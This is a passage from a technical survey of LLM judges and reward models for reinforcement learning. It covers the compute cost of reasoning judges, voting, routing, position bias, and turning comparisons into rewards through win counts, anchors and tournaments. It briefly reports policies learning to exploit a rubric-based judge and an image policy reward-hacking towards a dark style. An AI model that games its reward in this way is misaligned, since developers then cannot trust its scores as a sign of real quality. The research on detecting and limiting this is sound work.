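The difference in time is much larger. A model can process all its input at once, but it writes new tokens one at a time and has to load all its weights from memory for each one. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's A100 chip can load about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so writing takes at least 8 milliseconds per token, or 8 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about 0.05 seconds at the chip's peak speed. Serving systems narrow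 this gap by writing many judgements in parallel, so that each load of the weights produces a token for every judgement, but no single judgement finishes sooner.

The delay matters less when a judge can label all the data once, before training begins. *Reward Reasoning Model* used its judges this way to label preference data for 80,000 prompts, then trained another model on that data with DPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy can't be updated until the judge has graded its latest responses. This delay helps explain why, as *Reward Reasoning Model* notes, most earlier work on reinforcement learning after pretraining used only scalar models.

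Liu and colleagues, who used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as their gold evaluator, trained each policy on 32 A100s and ran the reasoning judge on another 32. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as the policy did. Based on the times they report for each stage, training a judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, less than running it for a single policy. These figures are for a pointwise judge. A pairwise judge, which compares the responses with each other, made policy training about six times slower.

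The number of tokens that reasoning adds also varies with the material. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues found that a Qwen3 judge with 4 billion parameters used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning on as with it off on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 11.2 times as many on Magpie Ultra, a set of synthetic instructions. A developer who estimates costs from one kind of request can therefore be wrong by a factor of three on another.

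### What longer reasoning buys

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by training three versions of a Qwen3-8B judge. Each version learned from justifications that the gold evaluator wrote at its low, medium or high reasoning setting. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the average length of its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
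|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each step up multiplies the length by almost five. The first raises agreement by 6.1 points, or about 3.9 for every 100 extra tokens, and the second by 3.4 points, or about 0.4 for every 100. The gains look steadier as a share of the remaining disagreement, which falls by 30% at the first step and 24% at the second. Each further reduction of similar size would take about five times as much text as the one before.

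The experiment probably overstates the first step, because the low-effort judge was trained on fewer and probably easier examples. The researchers dropped training examples that the gold evaluator scored differently at the lower setting than at the high one. This left 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and about 165,000 for each of the others.

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested the effect of reasoning length in another way, by limiting how many tokens a trained judge could use. If the judge was still reasoning at the limit, the researchers cut it off and allowed only a short final answer, so that it couldn't keep reasoning there. Higher limits raised accuracy on RewardBench for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

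Using a larger model is an alternative to longer reasoning. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, which is higher than the 8-billion-parameter judge with medium effort and 1.5 points lower than the one with high effort. If each judge reads 1,000 tokens, the larger model uses about 28 trillion operations and the high-effort judge about 32 trillion, but the larger model returns its score almost immediately.

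Training the judge on the right labels can also help more than reasoning does. Liu and colleagues trained pairwise versions of Qwen3-8B and tested how often the models' choices matched the gold evaluator's.

| Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge | Answer-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a judge | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After training | 90.0 | 94.8 |

The trained answer-only judge beats the untrained reasoning judge by 5 points. Reasoning still helps after training, cutting errors from 10.0% to 5.2%, but it uses extra compute on every response, while training is done only once.

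### Sampling many judgements

A judge can also use more computation by judging the same responses several times. DeepSeek built its DeepSeek-GRM judge to do this. The principles it writes for a request, such as accuracy or brevity, can differ between runs, and so can the scores it then gives. DeepSeek adds up each response's scores across runs and picks the response with the highest total.

Suppose response A scores 7, 6, 8 and 7 in four runs, and response B scores 5, 7, 6 and 6. The totals are 28 and 24, so A wins even though B scored higher in the second run. Ties are also rarer with totals, because a single run has only ten possible scores while the total of 32 runs can take 289 values.

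A bad run counts as much as a good one in this total, so DeepSeek also tried using a scalar model to filter the runs before adding up their scores. If the filter rejected the second and fourth runs in the example, the totals would be 15 and 11. The filter takes little compute compared with generating the judgements because it only reads them.

In DeepSeek's benchmark comparison, adding up the judge's scores from 32 runs raised its mean benchmark result by 3.1 points over one randomly sampled run, but the judge had to generate 32 times as much text. Filtering those runs added another 1.8 points and required only the filter on top.

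*Reward Reasoning Model* reports similar gains from majority voting. In the last two rows of this table, the judge picks the best of several responses through a series of comparisons, each decided by majority vote.

| Test | Runs in the vote | 7B: one run | 7B: vote | 32B: one run | 32B: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| PandaLM | 16 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
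| PPE, best of 32 responses | 5 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| MATH, best of 8 responses | 8 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

On MATH, eight times as many runs bought half a point or less.

### Why voting stops helping

Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge is right about a pair in 60% of its runs, a majority vote over 15 runs will be right 79% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of its runs, the majority will be right 21% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, voting doesn't change average accuracy. Voting makes the judge more consistent, which raises accuracy only if the judge favors the better response in most pairs.

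The results for the 7-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench fit this explanation. Voting over 16 runs cut its errors from 10.0% to 6.2% in the Reasoning category, where a single run can err because of a calculation mistake. Errors fell only from 29.6% to 28.5% on Chat Hard and from 19.3% to 18.7% on Safety. In these two categories, the judge apparently got largely the same items wrong in most runs, perhaps because it was misled by the same plausible answer or applied the wrong standard each time.

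Larger models can correct errors of this kind. DeepSeek's paper reports that repeated sampling can improve results more than a larger model does, but in *Reward Reasoning Model*'s results the larger model helps more. If its 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter judges write justifications of similar length, five runs of the small judge take slightly more compute than one run of the large one. On PPE, the five runs scored 68.2% and the single run 77.4%. On RewardBench, 16 runs of the small judge would take about 3.5 times as much compute as one run of the large one, and they scored 6.4 points lower.

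The two papers compare different model families, so neither result is general. Sampling a small judge repeatedly needs no new training, the runs can happen in parallel, and the model fits on smaller hardware. But a developer who already has a good larger judge should probably try that first.

### Turning reasoning on only when it pays

Since reasoning leaves many verdicts unchanged and makes a few wrong, a judge could use it selectively. Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which chooses for each pair whether a hybrid model should judge it with reasoning on or off. The router is a small neural network that takes as input an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the prompt and both responses, so it can choose before the judge writes anything.

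To train it, the researchers ran the judge on every training pair in both modes and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it took. The router's goal is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

where $\pi$ is now the router's rule for choosing a mode, $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the cost relative to judging without long reasoning, and $C$ is the budget. The limit applies to the average, so the router can spend heavily on one pair and save on another.

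Training enforces the budget through a penalty, $\lambda$, on each unit used. If reasoning about a pair would use 4 more units and the penalty is 0.02, reasoning is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 8 percentage points. If the router exceeds the budget, the penalty rises and fewer pairs qualify for reasoning.

A router can fail on new kinds of requests because its estimates come from old ones. To guard against this, RACER gives more weight to training pairs with low rewards. In the accuracy part of the objective, a pair's weight is proportional to $e^{(\bar r - r)/\tau}$, where $r$ is the pair's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\tau$ sets how cautious the router is. A wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one when $\tau = 1$, and about 7.4 times as much when $\tau = 0.5$. The cost part uses a similar formula that gives more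 weight to expensive pairs.

The researchers tested the two parts separately. They trained one router on WildGuardMix, where reasoning costs relatively little, and tested it on OffsetBias, where the cost ratio is 4.7. The version with extra weight on expensive pairs stayed within budget but lost some accuracy, while versions without that weight risked going over. They trained another router on Magpie Ultra, where reasoning costs much more. It had budget to spare on OffsetBias, so the extra weight on expensive pairs was of little use, and the version with extra weight on wrong verdicts was the most accurate. Developers therefore have to guess whether reasoning will cost more or less on future requests than on their training data.

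On new pairs from the same sources as its training data, RACER matched and often beat a judge that always reasoned, at about half the cost. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which it had not trained on, it was consistently more accurate than using reasoning on the same share of pairs chosen at random. Random choice is the right baseline because using reasoning more often tends to raise accuracy, however the pairs are chosen.

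With a budget of 4, RACER also beat three earlier routers at all three judge sizes, by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Two of them used less of the budget than RACER in every case, which may explain part of its lead over them. The third, RouteLLM-MF, used nearly the same amount as RACER, so that comparison is more informative. RACER led it by 2.8 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, 1.1 with the 4-billion-parameter judge and 1.8 with the 8-billion-parameter judge.

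Returns diminish here as well. The 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.7% when its average cost went from 2.0 to 2.9, then stayed at 86.7% when the cost went up to 3.6.

### Asking a stronger judge about unfamiliar pairs

A router can also choose between two different models. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a scalar model to judge every pair and send the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1. Their scalar model reads both responses together, as PairRM does. They built it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs.

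The method depends on what "uncertain" means. A predicted preference near 50% may show only that the two responses are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge can't add much. A pair can also be unlike anything in the training data, so that the prediction is unreliable even if it looks confident. Xu and colleagues route on this unfamiliarity, which they calculate as

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

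Here $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the pair's hidden state, and $\lambda$ is now only a scaling factor. After training, one more pass over the training data produces the matrix $\Sigma$, whose values are small for combinations of features that appeared often. $u$ is therefore close to 1 for a familiar pair and higher for an unfamiliar one. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. The calculation needs only one model and lowered the scalar model's accuracy by less than a point.

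This would be harder with an ordinary pointwise scalar model, because adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt changes no preference. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and see how much they disagree. Two pointwise copies might score a response 2 and 7 and still agree on every comparison, so the gap between their scores wouldn't show how reliable they are. Measuring disagreement about which of two responses is better avoids this problem, because a preference doesn't include an arbitrary constant.

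The table shows accuracy as the share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 increases. In the random columns, the same number of pairs is sent, but they are chosen at random. The shares are for RewardBench, and those for RM-Bench differ by at most 2.6 points.

| Share sent | RewardBench: uncertain pairs | RewardBench: random pairs | RM-Bench: uncertain pairs | RM-Bench: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
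| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 adds 4.3 of the 5.0 points it could add. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% adds 13.9 of 20.1. The scalar model is wrong much more often on RM-Bench, which leaves many errors among the pairs it keeps. Routing saves most when the scalar model is accurate and its errors are concentrated in pairs it flags as unfamiliar.

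Combining a scalar reward model with a reasoning judge can also work better than using either alone. In RewardBench's Chat category, the scalar model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, while the combination scored 98.3% with 42.5% of all pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1.

Comparing the routers by number of calls makes uncertainty routing look slightly better than it is, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on the uncertain pairs. Judging RewardBench took 540 seconds when 24.1% of pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty, and 361 seconds when the same number were chosen at random. In about the same time as the uncertainty router (541 seconds), the random router could send 42.5% of pairs, but it scored only 89.1%, compared with 90.6% for the uncertainty router. Sending every pair took 1,113 seconds, and using the scalar model alone took 107.

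These times depend on the set-up. The hosted DeepSeek-R1 accepted 200 requests a minute, so RewardBench's 2,985 pairs needed about 15 minutes however fast the model ran. The times show how long a developer with that limit would wait, but not how much computation DeepSeek-R1 used.

Xu and colleagues also used the router in reinforcement learning, with about 20,000 prompts and four responses to each. Sending all of the roughly 117,000 resulting pairs to DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly ten hours at 200 requests a minute. The router sent at most 18.3% of them, which would take a little under two hours. The policy trained at that setting won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.1% for a policy trained with the scalar model alone and 28.5% for one trained with a similar number of random calls. They didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it isn't clear how much of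 the possible improvement the router achieved.

### Sharing or shortening the written part

When a policy writes eight responses to a prompt, a pointwise reasoning judge writes eight justifications. Some of that work, such as deciding what a good answer needs, is the same for every response. Liu and colleagues had the gold evaluator write one rubric per prompt, which an answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters then used for every response to that prompt.

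Rubrics raised the untrained judge's agreement with the gold evaluator from 41.7 to 60.9, and the trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. The trained judge's score with rubrics was slightly above the 89.3 of the smaller judge that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens about each response. The rubric judge saved those tokens, but policies trained with it still learned to exploit it, a weakness that agreement doesn't measure. Writing the rubrics also required a much stronger model.

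Critique-out-Loud, a design from 2024, combines generative and discriminative reward modeling. The model writes a critique of a response, and a scalar head then computes a score from the response and the critique. This saves little text, because the scalar head replaces only the written verdict and the critique is nearly all of the output. The advantage is that a single run produces a fine-grained score. A judge that writes a whole number from 1 to 10 will often give two similar responses the same score, and may need several runs to separate them.

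Liu and colleagues get a graded score without adding a new head to the model. Their reasoning judge generates one justification, and they then average the marks from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. With either method, the judge still has to generate a justification, which is worthwhile only if it improves the score enough. It may not, as Feng and colleagues found with justifications from a model that hadn't been trained to write them.

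## How can a comparison be turned into a reward?

The most direct way to turn comparisons into rewards is to count wins. The judge compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt, or with a fixed set of reference responses, and the reward is the number of comparisons the response wins. In most experiments so far, policies trained on win counts did better than policies trained on scores or token probabilities from the same judge. However, counting wins usually takes more calls to the judge, and it mostly ignores how much better one response is than another.

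### Scoring and comparing

GRPO needs one number for each response in a group. A pointwise judge gives that number in one judgement per response and has no position bias, but its scores are coarse. If a judge scores eight responses on a scale of 1 to 10 and gives six of them a 7, those six get the same advantage, and the policy learns nothing about which of them is best. Formatting errors can add ties. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, records a 5 whenever it can't extract a score after three attempts.

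Preference pairs can still train a pointwise judge. In *IRPM* (2026), the judge samples several critiques and scores for each response in a pair, and each score's reward depends on how it compares with the scores for the other response. J1's pointwise version learns from a similar comparison. After training, such a judge needs only one response at a time.

A pairwise judge can detect differences that separate scores would hide, but its verdicts are less stable. Feng and colleagues measured this instability with the SAGE test suite, whose hard pairs resemble samples from a single policy. The second and third columns below show how often a verdict failed to reverse when the two answers swapped places. The last two show how often scoring and comparing favoured the same answer. All figures are percentages.

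| Judge | Swap changes verdict: easy | Swap changes verdict: hard | Formats agree: easy | Formats agree: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 | 68.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 | 69.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 46.7 | 53.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| Human annotators | 14.5 | 33.2 | – | – |

Even the most consistent judge gave unstable verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. The human figures come from 50 questions and aren't quite comparable. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as position bias.

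For the last two columns, Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice and averaged the two scores. They think comparing is better grounded, since a judge that scores a single answer has to rely on a poorly calibrated internal scale. SAGE has no labels, so it can't show which format was right when the two disagreed. The low agreement on hard pairs suggests that ties are common. Two formats that each picked a winner at random would agree half the time, but agreement is below 50% for every judge, as you'd expect if one format often returned a tie where the other picked a winner.

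### Position bias and cycles

Pairwise verdicts can also form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. SAGE's second measure counts the verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking, which includes changes due to both cycles and failed swaps. It covers 30 verdicts per question, two for each pair, and each pair that fails the swap test requires at least one change.

Cycles add little to this count. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the swap test on 25.0% of the hard pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, and its verdicts needed 4.08 changes per question. That leaves 0.33 changes per question for other contradictions. The same calculation leaves between about 0.2 and 0.9 for the other twelve judges and 1.5 for the human annotators, so the annotators' remaining verdicts contradicted each other more often.

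This measure understates the problem for training. A pair that fails the swap test fits either order in the ranking equally well, so it never counts as part of a cycle. A training system that judges each pair once, with the responses in random order, gets an arbitrary verdict on such a pair, and that verdict may well complete a cycle. Judging both orders and giving each response half a win when the verdicts conflict avoids this arbitrariness but requires twice as many judgments.

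Training a model as a judge usually makes it more consistent. Skywork-Critic failed the swap test on 44.0% of hard pairs, compared with 57.3% for the Llama model it started from. But JudgeLRM's 3-billion-parameter judge failed on 75.7%, more than its base model's 68.7%. Panels that combined the verdicts of three different models were only 2% to 4% less inconsistent on hard pairs than their best member.

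### Why token probabilities fail after reasoning

The probability that a generative judge assigns to a preference token can serve as a graded reward when the judge gives only an answer, because that probability can reflect uncertainty. This works less well for a judge that reasons first, because its justification usually determines the verdict before it generates the preference token.

*RRC* measured the probability that a pointwise reasoning judge trained on HelpSteer3 assigned to the positive verdict. It was below 0.1 for 42.3% of responses, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for only 11.7%.

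GRPO makes the problem worse. Suppose two responses get rewards of 0.999 and 0.998. The mean is 0.9985 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.999-0.9985}{0.0005} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.998-0.9985}{0.0005} = -1$$

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two samples, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Rewards of 1 and 0 would therefore have given the same result. A gap of 0.001 may come only from the wording of the two justifications, but it pushes the policy towards one response and away from the other as strongly as a larger gap would.

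In a larger group, the same gap can almost vanish. With rewards of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.02, the advantages are +0.580, +0.577, +0.575 and −1.732. The difference between the top two is about 0.002 instead of 2, because the fourth response has raised the standard deviation. The strength with which training separates two good responses therefore depends on whether the group also contains a bad one.

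Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The two responses would then get advantages of +0.0005 and −0.0005. That avoids amplifying noise, but the policy learns almost nothing from the pair, even if one response really is better.

### Averaging the distribution of scores

When a judge gives marks, developers can use the expected score, described earlier, instead of the most likely mark. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much this helps by prompting four models to mark responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. A correct ranking earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each response separately.

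| Judge | Top mark, explanation | Expected score, explanation | Top mark, no explanation | Expected score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Across all their settings, which included pairwise judging and a second benchmark, the average beat the top answer in 92 of 120 cases.

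Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, Llama's top marks tied on 35% of pairs. The expected score picked the right response on 69% of those pairs, while a tie earns 50% credit. This difference accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points Llama gained. For GPT-4o, ties account for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points. Extending the scale from 9 marks to 99 was a less reliable way to reduce ties. Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%.

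Explanations reduced the benefit because they narrowed the distribution. With marks rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's marks was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations often harm this kind of judging. However, they tested older models that wrote short explanations, and longer reasoning produced large gains in the Qwen3 experiments described earlier. Reasoning can make a judge more accurate while still making its scores less finely graded.

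In the same study, GPT-4o without explanations was 90.5% accurate when it chose between two responses and 88.0% accurate when it scored them separately. Llama was more accurate with separate scores (79.3%) than in any pairwise setting (76.8% at best). Comparing seems to require a judge that can make good use of the second response.

### Counting wins within a group

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) discards the probabilities and keeps only the verdicts. In its simplest form, which the researchers call self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and the reward for a response with $w$ wins is

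$$r = \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, set to 0.1 in the main experiments.

If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat a fourth response, D, then A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. GRPO gives A, B and C the same advantage, so the cycle's only harm is that they are not ranked against each other.

RRC can also repair the cycle using repeated votes. Suppose the judge compares each pair eight times and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts 8 votes, C, A, B contradicts 10, and B, C, A contradicts 12, so the rule chooses the first. Checking every possible order takes too long for large groups, so RRC instead accepts the most lopsided majorities first and discards any later one that would complete a cycle. Here, it discards C's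 narrow win over A.

| Response | Wins | Advantage | Wins after repair | Advantage after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

After the repair, training discourages C instead of encouraging it. This makes sense if the votes reflect real differences in quality, but if the three responses are about equally good, the tie described them better.

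Win counts only partly reflect the size of the difference between responses. The researchers argue that a much better response should beat more of its competitors, but when a judge's verdicts form a strict ranking, four responses always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are almost identical or very different. The repair step always produces such a ranking. Listwise judges, which rank several responses at once, have the same limitation. *RMGAP* converts a ranking of four into scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and in GRPO those scores would give the same advantages as the repaired column above. Win counts limit the damage from tiny differences in probability, but they can still turn a trivial preference into a substantial difference in reward.

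Win counts also always add up to the same total. Four responses produce six comparisons and six wins, so the average is 1.5 however good the responses are. Gao and colleagues show that training therefore can't raise the group's average reward, although GRPO still trains the policy to favor responses that beat the others. The policy can improve while the reward curve stays flat, so developers have to measure progress by other means.

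### Counting wins against anchors

RRC's second form, anchor-guided ranking, compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, or anchors, and counts how many it beats. It never compares the responses with each other, so no cycle can form among them. Two good responses can also tie. If four responses beat 4, 4, 3 and 0 of four anchors, their advantages are +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68.

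The average reward can now rise as the policy improves, but only up to a limit. Once every response beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. RRC takes its anchors from a fixed reference policy, so they don't get better during training. The RRC paper objects to taking anchors from the current policy because a response of unchanged quality would lose reward as the anchors improved. But GRPO cancels any drop in reward that the whole group shares, so this matters less than whether the anchors can still separate good responses from better ones. Newer anchors might do that for longer.

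Anchors also make position bias easier to handle. If the policy's response always comes first and the anchor second, any preference for the first position helps every response in the group equally, and much of that benefit cancels in the normalisation. Comparisons between responses in the same group can't all be arranged this way, because one response in each pair has to come second. RRC assigns positions at random in each comparison, which prevents a systematic advantage but adds noise.

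### The number of comparisons

Comparing all pairs among $m$ responses takes

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which grows with the square of $m$. *RRC* gives this formula but describes the growth as $m \log m$. A sorting algorithm could rank $m$ responses with about that many comparisons, but only by assuming that the verdicts contain no cycles. RRC's method asks the judge about every pair. With $n$ anchors, the number is $m \times n$.

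| Responses per prompt | All pairs | Eight anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 8 | 28 | 64 |
| 16 | 120 | 128 |
| 32 | 496 | 256 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 512 |

For $m$ responses, the anchor method needs fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs only when there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ anchors. The paper calls this case typical, but its main experiments use eight responses and eight anchors, so the anchor method makes more than twice as many comparisons. With eight votes per comparison, comparing all pairs takes 224 votes and the anchor method takes 512. A scalar model would score the same group in eight passes.

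### RRC's results

The researchers trained scalar and generative judges on 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, then used each judge to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy with GRPO. In the token-probability baseline, the reward is the probability that a response beats the one the policy generates with greedy decoding. The table shows results for policies that reason before answering and were trained with 8-billion-parameter judges. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 scores are win rates on chat prompts, with GPT-5 as the final evaluator.

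| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Token probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 | – |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
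| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, anchor ranking with voting beats the scalar model by 8.1 points. Of these, 2.6 come from replacing the scalar model with a generative one, 3.6 from replacing token probabilities with wins against anchors, and 1.9 from voting.

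Only the generative judge saw the written rationales in HelpSteer3, while the scalar judge learned from the preference labels alone, so the 2.6-point difference doesn't show that generating a verdict is better than returning a score. In the paper's comparison of 3-billion-parameter judges trained on the same pairs, the generative judge ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Yet the policy trained on its token probabilities scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2, barely above the 30.5 for the policy trained with the scalar judge. The researchers conclude that turning verdicts into probabilities wastes the generative judge's skill at ranking, but much of that skill may also come from the rationales.

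Comparing token probabilities with win counts is cleaner, because both use the same generative judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 40 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and any single gain of 2 or 3 points could be chance. But win counts also beat token probabilities with the smaller judge, on the other chat benchmarks, and when the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy instead of a Llama one. Voting improved scores less consistently. With the 8-billion-parameter judge and Llama policies that answer without reasoning, it lowered anchor ranking's AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2 to 34.8.

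Win counts draw on more judgements, which could explain their lead. To test this, the researchers used 3-billion-parameter judges and gave the token-probability method as many judge calls as RRC.

| Reward, equal number of judge calls | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, majority vote | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Token probability, averaged | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
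| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

Extra computation doesn't explain the lead on chat. Averaging probabilities over several justifications should restore some of the gradation lost with a single justification, but it did worse than a majority vote. In mathematics, the leads of 0.4 and 1.2 points over the majority vote are too small to mean much on 500 problems.

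Adding votes or anchors improved the policy, with diminishing returns. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 sometimes did slightly worse, perhaps because so many samples from one policy contain near-duplicates. Repairing cycles raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with the 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are close to the sampling error, which fits the evidence from SAGE that contradictions among stable verdicts are uncommon.

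More comparisons don't always make training longer. Anchor ranking took less time than comparing all pairs, though it made more than twice as many comparisons, and using eight times as many votes lengthened its training by only 1.2 hours. The researchers ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped judging with the policy's updates. With a larger judge or fewer chips, the extra comparisons would probably add more time.

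The scaling factor $\alpha$ also affected performance, which was stable between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined above 1. The paper attributes the decline to amplified noise. Another possible reason is that large win counts outweigh the format reward. By itself, $\alpha$ would cancel in GRPO's normalisation, but the researchers add a reward of 1 for correct format when the policy reasons, so $\alpha$ determines how much winning counts compared with format.

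### Tournaments

A tournament can rank a group with fewer comparisons than judging every pair. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy to research questions on the web and write long answers, with eight responses per prompt. In the simplest version, the judge compares the responses in pairs, the winner of each pair earns a point and advances, and the rounds continue until one response is left. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed for all pairs. The second-best response may meet the best in the first round and earn nothing, so the researchers shuffle the responses, repeat the tournament up to eight times and add up the points.

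The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench for policies trained with several kinds of reward from the same judge model, Qwen2.5 72B, after one and two passes through the training data. The untrained policy scored 32.1.

| Reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on several rubric items, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on several rubric items, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
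| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, mean of ten versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best version | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Win rates clearly beat a single overall score, and the policy trained on that score lost all its gains in the second pass. But absolute scores matched win rates by the end when used with GDPO, a variant of GRPO for rewards with several components. How the training algorithm combines scores can therefore matter as much as whether the judge compares responses.

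Yang and colleagues report that tournaments beat the strongest alternative by 4.52 points. That figure compares the best of ten tournament versions with the win rate, but GDPO scored slightly higher than the win rate. The average tournament version led GDPO by only 1.1 points. Scores also varied erratically with the number of repeats. In the second pass, the simplest tournament scored 53.0 with two repeats, 47.8 with three and 55.0 with four. Much of the best version's lead may therefore be due to chance. The judge model also served as the evaluator, so the scores measure how highly that model rated each policy and may not match independent ratings.

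### Win rates from ordinary scores

A developer can compute win rates without a pairwise judge by scoring a group of responses with any scalar reward model and taking the share of the group that each response outscores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, tested this with a pointwise reward model. When the policy trained on the raw scores, its images drifted towards a dark style, a form of reward hacking. The drift was much weaker when the policy trained on win rates computed from the same model's scores. Both runs used the same reward model, so the improvement came from the conversion to win rates.

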